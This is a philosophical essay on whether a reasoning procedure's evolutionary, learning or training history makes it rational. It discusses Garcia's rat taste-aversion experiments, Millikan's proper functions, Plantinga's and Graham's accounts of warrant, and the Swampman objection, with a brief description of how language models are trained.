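# Whether rationality can be defined by an agent's selection or training history

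## The question and the ideas needed to ask it

People who call a belief or choice rational mean that it came from good reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what makes reasoning good. A reasoning procedure is a repeatable way of forming beliefs or making choices from given information. Humans, other animals and some machines rely on such procedures. Evolution, learning or an engineer's training put most of them in place because of the results they produced. One proposal is that this kind of history is what makes a procedure rational. Others hold that the history is at most evidence of rationality, or that it is irrelevant.

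Rats follow something close to the procedure "avoid any food eaten before an illness". Stich's *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985) describes experiments in which the psychologist John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them sick. A single episode produced a strong aversion to the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats learned to avoid the taste, but not the cage where they had eaten or pellets of an unusual size. When they had eaten two things before falling ill, which one they avoided depended much more on novelty than on recency. Garcia (1981) recalls a companion experiment in which illness made rats avoid sweet water but not water that came with light and noise, while a shock to the feet did the reverse.

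Stich takes this procedure to be innate in rats and a product of natural selection. Whether it correctly identifies the cause of an illness depends on where the rat is. In the laboratory the radiation caused the illness, so a rat that blamed the food was wrong every time. In the wild, Stich suspects, most acute illness in rats comes from viruses and bacteria that do not travel in distinctive-tasting food, so the rat would usually be wrong there too. He knew of no study of rat epidemiology that would settle this, but he thought a biologist would not be puzzled if he turned out to be right, since selection may well favour extreme caution about poison over getting the right answer more often. None of this settles whether the procedure is rational, and one person might call it a sensible policy while another calls it a wild leap from a single case.

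### Three claims about history

Writers on evolution and reason often conflate three claims. The weakest is that history explains why an agent uses a procedure. For example, rats avoid suspect food because ancestors that did so had more offspring. A stronger claim is that this history is evidence that the procedure is rational. The strongest is that history makes the procedure rational, so that being rational consists in having the right kind of past.

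The explanation does not entail either of the bolder claims. Accepting or dismissing something solely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A chemist may first think of a molecule's structure in a dream, and if measurements later support it, the dream does not count against it. The same is true of procedures. "Rats that avoided suspect food left more young" is a statement about survival and descent, not about truth, evidence or good reasons. Anyone who concludes from it that the rats' procedure is rational has to add and defend a premise connecting survival and descent to rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* describes a similar separation in the theory of knowledge. In 1938, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery from the context of justification, and left the way people actually think to psychology.

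Still, origins can be evidence. If a factory throws out every thermometer that misreads by more than a degree, a buyer has some reason to trust its thermometers before testing one. The reason lies in a link between the process and the quality, and probability theory gives the strength of the link:

odds after learning that selection kept the procedure = odds before × (chance that selection keeps a rational procedure ÷ chance that it keeps an irrational one)

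Suppose selection is four times as likely to keep a rational procedure as an irrational one. Learning that selection kept a procedure then raises even odds that it is rational to four to one, a probability of 80 percent. If selection keeps both kinds equally often, the history is no evidence of rationality, and if selection favours hasty caution over accuracy, the odds could fall.

People who take history as evidence usually think the ratio is high. *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew 2008) quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who wrote that under natural selection organisms "either know the elements of logic or become posthumous". *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, a reply to Stich that Cambridge University Press put online in 2022, lays out a more detailed version of the argument. On this version, true beliefs help survival more than false ones, so strategies that reliably produce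 true beliefs have a selective advantage. Reliable strategies are rational, and humans evolved, so humans use rational strategies. The paper calls this argument tempting and finds fault with some of Stich's criticisms of it, but also raises its own objections. Stich denies both claims the argument depends on, that selection favors reliable strategies and that reliable strategies are rational.

The claim that history makes a procedure rational does not need the ratio, because it does not treat the past as evidence of something else. Stich considers the simplest form of this claim, on which "rational" means "favoured by natural selection". He objects that this turns the evolutionary argument into a tautology and misses the point of the psychology of reasoning. When Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird asked 128 university students which cards they had to inspect to test an "if ... then" statement,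 five got it right. The result matters because the others broke a rule of logic, and the experiment was not meant to find out whether their habits had evolved. Stich's objection seems fair against the simple definition, but it has less force against one that requires selection for a particular effect, such as true belief.

The history of a belief is easy to confuse with the history of a procedure. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, against accounts of justified belief that ignore why the person holds the belief. Suppose a juror has heard good evidence of guilt but believes the defendant guilty only because of the defendant's accent. Goldman proposed asking whether a reliable process produced and sustains the belief. That question is about what went on in the juror, and how human beings came to have such processes is a separate question. In the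 simple form of Goldman's test, it makes no difference whether a reliable process came from evolution, a teacher or an accident.

### What "rational" can mean

The rats' procedure might pass one test of rationality and fail another. Epistemic rationality is rationality in belief, judged by truth, evidence and coherence, which is consistency among an agent's beliefs, probabilities or preferences. Practical rationality is rationality in choice, judged by how well the choice serves the agent's ends. Rysiew points out that the two can't be distinguished simply as being about beliefs and actions, because a belief can also serve goals that have nothing to do with truth. For example, a patient's groundless optimism may speed her recovery. Rysiew reports that, on the majority view, a connection with truth distinguishes epistemic rationality. One measure of that connection is reliability, the share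 of true beliefs among those a procedure produces in a specified range of conditions.

An invented example shows how far usefulness and reliability can diverge. Suppose that the suspect food causes one illness in ten, and that a rat loses 1 unit of nourishment by avoiding a harmless food and the equivalent of 100 by eating a poisonous one again. A rat that always avoids the food loses 0.9 units on average, while one that always eats it loses 10, so avoidance is the better policy. Yet the belief "that food made me ill", formed after every illness, would be true only 10 percent of the time. A more careful rat would put the chance at one in ten and still avoid the food, so an observer cannot tell from the behaviour which belief a rat holds, or whether it has one at all. Stich anticipates the objection that an aversion is not a belief. He replies that selection could equally well produce rules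 of inference that are usually wrong but right when it matters most.

In 2006 the biologist Alex Kacelnik sorted the meanings of "rational" by academic discipline. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, restates his three categories. PP-rationality, the sense common in philosophy and psychology, means that a decision comes from appropriate reasoning. E-rationality, from economics, means that an agent's choices are consistent: one stable ranking of the options could have produced them all, whatever actually happened in the agent's head. For example, an agent that takes A over B and B over C must also take A over C. B-rationality, from biology, means that behaviour maximises inclusive fitness. Fitness is success in leaving descendants or gene copies, relative to others in the population. Inclusive fitness also counts the effect of an animal's behaviour on its relatives'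 offspring, with more weight for closer kin.

An agent can be rational in one of these senses and not in another, because having reasons, choosing consistently and leaving descendants are different things. A sorting machine that always picks the heavier of two parcels is consistent but has no reasons. Someone looking for a flat may have a decent reason for each comparison and still go round in a circle, preferring the first to the second for its rent, the second to the third for its light, and the third to the first for its distance from work. A couple who decide after careful thought to have no children may be rational by the philosopher's and the economist's standards but not by the biologist's. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two colleagues, who worked with birds, with showing that the economists' axioms are neither necessary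 nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. They are not sufficient because an animal that always prefers the less nourishing of two foods is consistent but may starve.

It makes little sense to ask whether selection made a procedure rational without first saying what "rational" means. Selection is closely related to B-rationality, though a habit that raised fitness among an animal's ancestors can lower it in a new environment. Its connection to appropriate reasoning is weaker, because selection acts on reasoning only through its effects, and a procedure that had the same effects with no reasons behind it would have done just as well.

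### Three processes of selection

Bhui and colleagues list three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary in their traits, the traits are heritable, and they affect fitness. Traits that raise fitness can then spread over generations. If a way of reasoning spreads this way, it does so because of what it led the reasoner's ancestors to do in the environment where they lived. This process is slow. Bhui and colleagues put the period of selection for the gene that lets adults digest milk at 2,000 to 20,000 years.

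Learning by reward happens within one life. The agent acts, something good or bad follows, and the agent becomes more or less likely to act that way again. In a simple model, the agent keeps an estimate V of what an action is worth, and after each outcome r it moves the estimate part of the way towards r: new V = V + a(r − V). If a is 0.5 and V starts at 0, three rewards of 1 take V to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. What the agent learns depends on the feedback it gets. Bhui and colleagues mention the "hot stove effect", in which an early bad experience keeps an agent from trying a potentially rewarding option again. The rats' procedure carries the same risk, because an animal that never touches the food again cannot find out that it was harmless. The aversion has two histories, because natural selection made rats ready to connect taste with illness, and learning then attached that readiness to a particular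 taste.

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gets its procedures from training in stages. It starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers set at random. In pretraining, it works through a very large body of text and at each point gives a probability to every possible next piece, which is a word or part of a word. The error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. An algorithm repeatedly calculates how a small change in each number would affect the error, then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce it. Developers usually then train the model on sample conversations, followed by reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, which are scored by human judges, a second model that imitates such judges, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. The algorithm then makes the high-scoring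 kind of answer more likely. Scores may match the truth closely, as when a program checks a sum, or loosely, as when a judge merely likes the answer. Training gives the model a selection history in the broad sense because it strengthens procedures for their effects, even though no population of models needs to reproduce or die. The counterpart of an ancestral environment is the training distribution, the range and frequency of the situations that the training contained.

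### Quine's proposal and the three views

As long as philosophers accepted Reichenbach's division of labour, none of this had much to do with epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, attacked the division. He criticised the attempt to found science on sense experience, which aimed to translate statements about physical objects into statements about sensations and to prove truths about the objects from the sensations. Quine thought that the proof had been hopeless since David Hume, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. The translation, which Rudolf Carnap came nearest to achieving in 1928, fails because a single statement about objects typically has no observable consequences of its own; only a substantial body of theory has them. Quine therefore proposed to "settle for psychology". Epistemology would become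 "a chapter of psychology and hence of natural science", and would study how a human being gets from meagre sensory input to a whole picture of the world. He added that evolution could help to clarify induction, the inference from observed cases to unobserved ones.

If studying reasoning means studying how it comes about, the difference between good and bad reasoning must be found in its causes or be lost. Jaegwon Kim argued in 1988 that Quine's programme loses it. The programme studies which inputs cause which beliefs, not which beliefs the inputs justify, and Kim held that epistemology without justification is no longer epistemology. *Naturalism and Rationality* finds this lack of norms more worrying than Quine's failure to answer the sceptic. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* reads Quine differently, observing that he pursued normative questions both early and late in his career,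 in work that nobody could sensibly count as psychology. Even on that reading, someone who gives up the old foundations but still calls procedures rational has to say what sets the standard.

On the history view, a procedure is rational because of what it, or the mechanism behind it, was selected to do, so the rats' procedure might be rational even when it fails. On the performance view, a procedure is rational if it works well for its user in a specified environment, however it arose. The same procedure could then be rational in a barn and irrational in Garcia's laboratory. On the independent-standard view, the norms of rationality don't depend on what selection favoured or what happens to succeed, so a creature that infers a cause from one coincidence may be reasoning badly even if it avoids many poisonings.

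## The view that selection history sets the standard of rationality

Defenders of the history view start from cases like a heart that is too diseased to pump blood but is still supposed to pump it. The heart's present condition can't explain why it is supposed to pump, and nobody assigned it that function. Bodies seem to have standards that nobody set, and reasoning may have standards of the same kind.

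Graham (2023), in *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions*, describes what an explanation of such standards has to cover. It has to distinguish a thing's function from its other effects, since a heart makes a regular noise as well as pumping blood, but the noise is not its function. It has to allow for malfunction, since a broken coffee maker is still for making coffee. It has to separate working properly from succeeding, since a car on a garage lift may be in perfect working order without transporting anyone. It also has to show how a function helps to explain why the thing is there. A mere tendency to produce an effect does none of this. A rock on a slope tends to roll down, for example, but it has not failed at anything if it stays put.

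What is typical cannot set the standard either. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga points out in *Warrant: A First Approximation* (1993) that if a nuclear disaster blinded nearly everyone, the few people who could still see would not have defective eyes. In *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), the philosopher Ruth Millikan rejects the suggestion that a mouse is supposed to do whatever it would do in the average conditions for mice. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would be those of outer space, and the suggestion would imply that the remaining mouse is supposed to explode. The best conditions for mice also fail as a standard, because they include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that the relevant conditions are those in which the dispositions of mice actually helped earlier mice to survive.

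Natural selection can explain why a heart is "supposed to" pump blood without adding anything to nature. Earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped the animals that had them live and breed, and today's animals have hearts partly for that reason. The sound that hearts make did not contribute to this. The history involves only ordinary cause and effect, and a diseased heart is still supposed to pump because it too descends from hearts that pumped. If reasoning has the same sort of past, "you ought not to have concluded that" may be no more mysterious than "it ought to be pumping". This is the best reason to take the history view seriously, and a good one, because rival views have to find the standard for reasoning somewhere else.

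### Millikan's definition

Millikan set out the definition in 1984, in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*, where it takes up two chapters. She called the thing defined a "proper function"; it is the selected function of a trait. In the rough version that Millikan gave in 1989, an item has the function of producing an effect F if:

1. the item is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy;
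2. some of those earlier items actually produced F, partly because of the properties that the copying passed on;
3. the item exists now partly because they did so.

This description is still too broad. Millikan, in the later essay *Biofunctions*, points out that it fits every stage of a repeating cycle. Rain fills the rivers, the water evaporates, clouds form and it rains again, yet rain does not have the purpose of keeping the cycle going. She therefore also requires that the lineage survived because of a correlation between the trait and the effect. A correlation needs negative cases as well as positive ones, so the trait must in effect have beaten actual competitors. Graham's example is a population of green and brown beetles living on brown trees. Birds see and eat more of the green ones, brown beetles have brown offspring, and eventually every beetle is brown. Camouflage is then the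 function of the brown colour, and would remain its function even if the trees turned white and the colour no longer hid the beetles.

The definition doesn't require the items to succeed usually. The earlier ones need only have produced the effect often enough to make a difference to what survived, and how often that is depends on how much effort the attempts take and how much the successes bring. Suppose a mating display takes a bird 1 unit of effort, attracts a mate one time in twenty, and is worth 50 units when it does. The average return is 2.5 units for 1 unit of effort, so birds that display will leave more young than birds that don't, even though 95 percent of displays fail. According to Graham, only one sperm in a billion fertilises an egg. A heart, by contrast, has to pump all the time. A reasoning procedure could therefore have the function of producing true beliefs and still produce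 mostly false ones.

A second way of acquiring a function matters even more for reasoning. People reason about things like tax forms and chess openings, which played no part in their ancestors' reproductive success. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, reports a common objection to Millikan's theory of thought, that it cannot account for thoughts about things that had no relevance in our evolutionary past. Millikan answers that functions can be derived. If a mechanism has the function of bringing about F, and normally does so by producing some other item, then that item also has the function of bringing about F, even if nothing like it ever existed before. A can opener built on an entirely new principle is for opening cans, even if it never opens one. In the same way, a new habit of thought might get its function from the learning mechanism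 that produced it.

The definition is not a theory of rationality, and Millikan did not offer it as one. In *Biofunctions* she says that she took "proper" from its Latin root, meaning "one's own", and did not intend it to evaluate anything. By "norm" she means any measure from which things can depart, so even an average counts. On this reading, a procedure that fails to perform its function has departed from a measure, but it does not follow that anyone has reasoned badly. Graham goes further and treats performing a function as an evaluative standard.

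That extra step looks doubtful in the case of "segregation distorters", genes described by the philosopher David Buller. They disrupt the formation of sperm so that 95 to 99 percent of a male's working sperm carry the gene. A male that inherits two copies is sterile or dies young. Disrupting sperm explains why these genes survive, so by the simple definition it is their function, but biologists do not call it one. Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, has proposed adding a requirement to the definition to exclude such cases. That may be sensible, but anyone who adds the requirement has begun to sort the effects of selection into good and bad ones, using a principle that does not come from the mere fact that selection kept the gene.

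### Applying the definition to reasoning

In 2002 the philosopher Carolyn Price examined what follows if norms of reasoning work like the norm for hearts. On the theory she considered, any requirement to think rationally exists because rational thinking is biologically normal for human beings, with "normal" understood historically. Unlike other theories of rationality, this one therefore implies that we are supposed to think rationally only if adult human beings sometimes did so in the past.

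On the historical theory, a trait can have a function that it usually fails to perform, as sperm do, but it must have succeeded sometimes. Ideal standards of rationality may never have been met even once. One such standard requires all of a person's beliefs to be consistent with one another. Checking 100 separate beliefs by brute force would mean considering every combination of true and false, which is 2 to the power of 100, or about 10 to the power of 30. At a billion combinations a second, this would take about 40 trillion years. There are more efficient methods, but guaranteeing consistency across everything a person believes is plausibly beyond any human who has ever lived. If rationality requires that guarantee, no ancestor ever left descendants by thinking rationally, and the historical theory implies that we are not supposed to be rational at all.

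A defender could lower the standard to whatever an agent's ancestors actually did, but the theory could then no longer be used to criticise common mistakes, which is much of what people want from a theory of rationality. Those ancestors presumably jumped to conclusions quite often and benefited enough from it to reproduce, so if everything that helped them counts as rational, jumping to conclusions does too.

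Price's solution is to assign the function to the mechanisms that govern learning. In the model she suggests, some of these mechanisms have the function of making a person learn to reason almost optimally, by some particular measure. A procedure is rational if those mechanisms favour it, or at least do not reject it. For them to have this function, it is enough that such mechanisms moved people some way towards better reasoning and that this helped to preserve the mechanisms, even if nobody in the past reasoned ideally. Suppose a fisherman predicts storms from an ache in his knee. After enough calm days with a sore knee, a working mechanism of this kind would lead him to drop the habit. If he turned to the colour of the evening sky and the predictions held up, the mechanism would leave the new habit in place, and that habit would be rational even if no one had used it before.

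This is an improvement, because it lets people criticise an old and widespread procedure while still locating the standard in their history. But "not rejected" is a lenient test. A belief about the afterlife, say, never meets an outcome that could count against it, so the habits behind it might pass without ever being tested. The test also seems to need a condition that the mechanism is in working order. A mechanism, like a heart, keeps its function when it breaks down, and a brain injury that left the fisherman unable to learn from failed predictions should not make his knee a rational guide to the weather. The verdicts of Price's model also depend on which kind of optimality the learning mechanisms have the function of approaching, such as accuracy or success in getting food and mates.

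### Design plans and true belief

Function-based accounts of knowledge directly address the problem of broken mechanisms. Plantinga uses "warrant" to mean whatever must be added to a true belief to make it knowledge, and his theory starts from the claim that reliability is not enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* retells his case of Sam, who has a brain lesion that causes mostly false beliefs. One of the processes it sets off makes Sam believe that he has a brain lesion. That process is perfectly reliable, since it occurs only in people who have one, yet Sam does not know that he has a lesion. Plantinga explains that the belief came from a malfunction.

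Plantinga therefore requires that the faculties behind a belief work as they are supposed to. A design plan sets this standard by specifying how a thing should respond in various circumstances and for what purpose. For example, a resting human heart should beat about 50 to 80 times a minute, while a rate of 160 might be healthy in a bird. But properly working faculties are not enough for warrant. In Plantinga's example, someone with excellent faculties wakes up on a planet near Alpha Centauri, where invisible elephants give off radiation that makes people believe a trumpet is sounding. The resulting belief has little warrant, so Plantinga adds that the environment must suit the faculties.

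Two more requirements concern the plan itself. In *Warrant: The Sober Truth*, Plantinga (2000) holds that a belief has warrant only if the part of the plan behind it aims at truth, since some of our mechanisms may exist to produce beliefs that comfort us or help us through a dangerous illness. He also requires a high probability that beliefs formed according to the plan are true. An apprentice god might try to build truth-seeking creatures but do it so badly that they confuse horses with hearses even when everything in them works as intended.

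Plantinga is not a straightforward supporter of the history view. He says that a design plan might come from evolution without any designer, but elsewhere he argues that no naturalistic account of functions succeeds, and he thinks God is in fact the source. Warrant also differs from rationality. In a similar case on the same planet, radiation makes the visitor believe that a large grey object is nearby, and Plantinga says this belief may be rational in every sense of the word and still have little warrant. Defenders of the history view can borrow his structure, in which a mechanism has a job, a way of doing it and a setting for which it is suited.

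In a series of papers from 2010 to 2014, Graham used selection to fill in that structure. He argued that a belief has warrant when it comes from a normally working process whose selected function is to form true beliefs reliably. He included "reliably" because a process can have a function that it rarely fulfills, as sperm rarely fertilize an egg. A belief-forming process might likewise have persisted because it occasionally produced a very valuable true belief, and its function would then be to form true beliefs even though it seldom did. Hearts that pumped reliably, by contrast, were selected over hearts that did not, so the function of a heart is to pump reliably. If a belief-forming process has a history like the heart's, it must be reliable in normal conditions, because it could not have acquired its function unless earlier versions had formed true beliefs often enough in those conditions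 by working in the same way.

The step is valid, but it shows only that any process with this function is reliable where it evolved. Whether human perception, memory or inference has this function depends on what selection favoured. Graham himself says that some belief-forming processes may not have the function of producing true beliefs. He also now prefers a different theory of functions, on which a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that helped to maintain the organism and so the trait itself. On this theory, a heart gets its function from its own earlier beats. The theory still defines functions by history, but the history is that of one organism and need not involve selection among competitors. Part of its appeal is that it gives functions to some creatures without ancestors, a case that defenders of the performance view emphasise.

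Rats that avoid suspect food meet the standard of a simpler history view but not that of Graham's account of warrant. If Stich is right about illness in wild rats, selection kept their procedure because it avoids the occasional poison, not because it is accurate about causes. The procedure performs that function often enough, as a mating display does. But if rats have beliefs, a belief that the food caused the illness would lack warrant on Graham's account even in the wild, where everything is working normally.

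### Adaptive problems as the standard

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby would not consider the rats' inaccuracy a defect. In 2021 they argued that evolutionary biology supplies a "meta-normative" theory of rationality, one that determines which norms to use when judging a mind. Psychologists usually judge people by logic, probability theory or expected utility theory, which ranks options by the average value of their outcomes, weighted by probability. Cosmides and Tooby ask what justifies using those standards. They say that in ordinary speech, a process is rational when it is well designed for achieving a goal. Eating charcoal, for example, is a poor way to satisfy hunger but sensible after swallowing poison. Logic and statistics serve goals, such as producing scientific knowledge, that played no part in shaping the human mind.

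They propose judging an evolved mechanism by first working out which recurring problem it evolved to solve and what information was available to solve it. The problem has to be one whose solution helped ancestors reproduce. An analysis of what would count as a good solution then serves as the standard.

Cosmides and Tooby's best example is Wason's card problem. When the rule is an ordinary "if ... then" statement, such as "if a bird is a swan, then it is white", fewer than 25 percent of people look for exactly the cases that could break it. When the rule is a bargain, such as "if you borrow my car, you must fill the tank", 65 to 80 percent look for the right cases, which are the person who borrowed the car and the person who left the tank empty. Cosmides and Tooby explain the difference by a mechanism for detecting cheats. Animals need one because cooperation can't evolve among those that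 keep helping others who never help in return. The mechanism searches for people who may have taken a benefit without meeting the condition for it, whether or not that is the logically correct search. It is therefore right by the standard of logic only when the two searches coincide, though it is well designed throughout by the standard of the problem it solves.

This seems a sound way to discover how minds work, and it produced predictions that a list of logical errors would not have suggested. But it has a gap as a theory of what makes reasoning rational. The charcoal example works because someone who is hungry or poisoned has a goal. The conclusion, however, is about an adaptive problem, and the person reasoning may not have reproduction as a goal. A couple who have decided against children, for example, have no use for a mechanism that is superbly designed to produce them. Cosmides and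 Tooby can fairly reply that they are assessing the mechanism, not the couple. But then a person can be irrational while every mechanism in her head is rational, and the theory no longer addresses what people usually want to know when they ask whether somebody is being reasonable.

### Optimism that pays

Suppose that selection kept a tendency to overestimate one's chances because the tendency keeps people trying. Whether it did is a question for biology, but a defender of the history view should be able to say what would follow if it did. An invented case shows how this could happen. A hunt takes 1 unit of effort, succeeds 20 percent of the time and yields 10 units when it does, so the average gain is 10 × 0.2 − 1 = 1. People are timid, however, and give up whenever they put their chances below a half. A hunter who accurately estimates a 20 percent chance stays at home and gains nothing,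 while one who estimates 60 percent goes out and gains 1 unit on average. Over many generations, the hunters who overestimate would have more descendants, and the selected function of their inflated estimates would be to motivate them.

On the simplest form of the history view, the optimistic procedure is rational because it does what it was selected to do. It is also rational by Cosmides and Tooby's standard, provided the inflated estimate is a good solution to the problem. A defender can limit this claim to practical rationality. But the hunter's estimate of 60 percent is a belief about how likely he is to succeed, and it is wrong. His evidence might even include a long record of one success in five. A theory of rationality that gives no grounds for criticizing him as a believer leaves out epistemic rationality.

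Plantinga and Graham avoid this by making truth the function that counts. Plantinga includes his clause about truth for exactly this kind of case, and Graham's condition that a process have true belief as its function has the same effect. The optimistic hunter's faculties may be working well in their natural setting, but his estimate has no warrant because the mechanism that raised it was for something other than truth. This is surely the better verdict, but it raises a problem for the history view. Selection kept some mechanisms for getting things right and others for keeping spirits up, in both cases because the effect helped their owners reproduce. We can use the past to identify each mechanism's function, but not to rank truth above encouragement.

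Looking for the one true function of believing doesn't help either. Millikan notes that most traits have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, and that no biological device has a single function that is *the* function. Eyes give an animal true information about where the fruit is, which gets it fed, which keeps it alive, which lets it breed. Selection depends on the whole series, so someone who stops at "true information" does so because of an interest in knowledge.

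One reply from defenders is that a theory of warrant is concerned with truth from the start. Warrant is by definition the quality that puts a belief on a good route to truth and knowledge, so a theory of warrant picks out truth-producing mechanisms, just as a theory of camouflage picks out coloured skins. This focus is not arbitrary, but it means that the concept of knowledge supplies the goal, and selection history explains what it would be to work properly towards that goal. Defenders who reply this way therefore give up the claim that history alone sets the standard.

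A bolder reply is that the system of belief as a whole has truth as its function, and the optimistic mechanism is an exception that exploits it. The hunter's inflated estimate gets him out of the house only because he acts on his beliefs, and acting on beliefs is useful only if most of them are true. The example gives this reply some support, since the false belief only cancels out the hunter's timidity, and a braver hunter with an accurate estimate would do just as well. But the exception has its own history of selection. Defenders of the reply have to explain why the function of the whole should overrule the function of the part, and they can't do so by appealing to selection, because selection preserved both.

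In Price's model, the outcome depends on what the learning mechanisms have the function of optimising. If their function is to move people towards accurate beliefs, a long run of failed hunts should lead the mechanisms to reject the hunter's estimates. If their function is to move people towards whatever benefits them, the mechanisms should leave the estimates alone, because the hunts are beneficial on average. Whether history can determine the function again depends on whether there is a fact about which of these two effects helped to preserve the mechanisms. There may be such a fact, and if the effect was accuracy, a defender of the history view could say that human beings are supposed to reason accurately. In a species whose mechanisms were preserved by the other effect, the standard would be different, and it would be rational for its members to believe whatever benefited them.

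### Reasoning outside its old environment

The rats in Garcia's laboratory were mistaken because they faced a cause of illness that their ancestors never met, not because anything was wrong with the rats themselves. Human vision fails in a similar way. A green car looks green at noon and at sunset because the visual system corrects for changes in daylight, but it looks brown under a sodium street lamp. Millikan's definition handles these cases easily, because it allows that an item may fail to perform its function when it is not defective but the background conditions that helped its predecessors are missing.

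It is harder to say whether reasoning in such a place is rational, and proper functionalists, the philosophers who tie warrant to functions, disagree. Plantinga says that a belief formed in the wrong environment lacks warrant. Michael Bergmann keeps Plantinga's other requirements, drops the one about the environment and calls the result justification. He argues from the case of a person whom aliens have kidnapped, put in a vat and connected to a computer that feeds her false experiences. Nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is now false, but she responds to her experience as any sensible person would, so it seems wrong to call her beliefs unjustified.

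Graham treats the disagreement as a matter of degree and distinguishes five grades of warrant. The lowest requires only that a belief come from a normally working process whose function is to produce true beliefs reliably. The victim in the vat keeps this grade but loses the next, which also requires normal conditions. A higher grade requires that the belief be true because the process worked, and a still higher one that it be true in a way that could not easily have gone wrong. Plantinga also came to see that being on the right planet was not enough. Someone on earth with sound faculties who glances at a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago gets the time right, but only by luck. He therefore added that the immediate surroundings must not be misleading.

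A critic may object that the lowest grade is worth little to the victim in the vat. If her process would produce true beliefs at home, it would justify them at home, but nothing follows about the vat. Graham answers that, for a process with the right history, working normally just is working in the way that reliably produced true beliefs. The victim therefore meets a standard that has truth built into it, even while she is wrong about everything. This explains why her beliefs differ from guesses and why a sound process deserves some credit even in a deceptive environment. It is less help to anyone who must decide whether to rely on the process in her current environment.

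The reply is weaker still when the move is permanent. If a people had lived under sodium lamps for a thousand years, it would be odd to still call their colour judgements well formed because their ancestors lived in daylight. The defender's best answer is that selection is not confined to genes. Graham reports a broader definition from the philosopher Justin Garson, on which an activity can be a trait's function if it led the trait to persist when its competitors did not, even if no offspring were involved. Trial-and-error learning fits that definition. When a person tries different ways of judging colours and keeps the one that works better, that way of judging gets a new function suited to the new light. Price's model has the same advantage, because the mechanisms that endorse a procedure keep operating after the environment has changed.

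How much this helps depends on whether the agent gets feedback. The fisherman with the aching knee finds out what the weather does whether or not he trusts his knee, but Garcia's rats get no feedback about the food because they no longer eat it. Their learning mechanism receives no evidence against the aversion, so the aversion passes the lenient half of Price's test, both in the laboratory and in the wild.

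## The view that present performance sets the standard

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that he was standing beside a swamp when lightning destroyed him and, by chance, turned a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, which philosophers call Swampman, walks off and talks and acts as Davidson would have. It has no ancestors and no designer, and none of its parts exists because of what earlier parts of that kind did. By Millikan's definition, its heart therefore does not have the function of pumping blood, and its brain has no function.

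Suppose Swampman comes to a car park, counts eleven cars, watches three leave and concludes that eight remain. Davidson would have reached the same conclusion by the same steps. The two differ only in their pasts, so if Davidson's reasoning would have been rational, it is hard to see what Swampman's lacks. More generally, if two agents reason in the same way from the same information in the same surroundings, neither is more rational than the other. Two such agents can have different pasts, as Swampman and Davidson do, so the past of a procedure can't be part of what makes it rational.

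This conclusion leaves open what does set the standard. Someone could accept it and still think that the norms of reasoning hold regardless of what succeeds. But the most obvious similarity between Swampman's counting and Davidson's is that both give the right number, so many people who reject history as the standard adopt present performance instead.

In 1993, Ernest Sosa used the Swampman case against Plantinga's theory of warrant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he thought Swampman could have warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away", although no design plan covers him. David Copp, in a passage that Graham quotes, extends the point to all human beings. He writes that perhaps they popped into existence out of thin air, and that nothing in epistemology depends on whether selection produced their minds. If biologists discovered that Copp's story was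 true, people might sensibly check their faculties more carefully. But if the checks went well, it would be odd to call human reasoning defective because of its origin.

### Replies to Swampman and what they cost

Plantinga and Graham have both doubted, for different reasons, that Swampman is possible. Their doubts don't help the history view much, because evolution produces less extreme cases. Every trait that selection favoured first appeared in an individual before selection had favoured it. If a mutation gives a child a better way of judging distances, she judges them better than others do, and her great-grandchildren judge them no better than she did. Anyone who says that only the great-grandchildren judge well has to explain what improved between her generation and theirs.

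Plantinga has also argued, with Kenneth Boyce, that Swampman forms true beliefs only by accident, like someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock. But the two accidents seem different, because the stopped clock would have shown the same time an hour later, whereas Swampman would have believed that nine cars remained if nine had remained. He is lucky to have this ability at all, just as a walker who finds a working watch on a beach is lucky to have it but isn't guessing when she reads the time.

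Other replies try to explain away the feeling that Swampman reasons well. Bergmann suggests that people approve of Swampman's beliefs only because the beliefs seem a fitting response to his experience, and that they seem fitting only to people inclined to think of him as working properly. Boyce and Andrew Moon trace the feeling to the principle that if one person's belief has warrant, so does the same belief when someone else forms it in the same way in a similar environment. They argue that this principle has counterexamples, which would remove some support for the Swampman argument, since its first premise closely resembles the principle. But a principle that fails in general may still hold in a particular case, and neither reply identifies a fault in how Swampman counted the cars.

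Graham grants Swampman less than most people do. He argues that at the moment of creation Swampman is not Davidson's equal as a believer, even if their brains match. Swampman's apparent memories of childhood are false. He has never met the people from whom Davidson learned things, or worked through the arguments that convinced Davidson. Even if he seems to see a red ball, no light from the ball has yet entered his eyes. All of this is true, but it concerns the history of Swampman's beliefs and doesn't count against a belief that he forms an hour later by looking and counting. Graham accepts that the objection could still be made about beliefs formed after the lightning but before Swampman's faculties have had time to acquire functions, though he thinks intuitions about that interval are, or should be, shaky.

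He adds that, on the prevailing view in the philosophy of mind, Swampman at first has no perceptions or beliefs with a definite content, because a mind must interact with things before its states can be about them. Davidson himself denied that the creature had thoughts. On this view, Swampman could not at first reason well or badly. But this reply makes the defence of a theory of rationality depend on a disputed theory of meaning. It also does not address the child with the mutation, since she has plenty of beliefs about distances.

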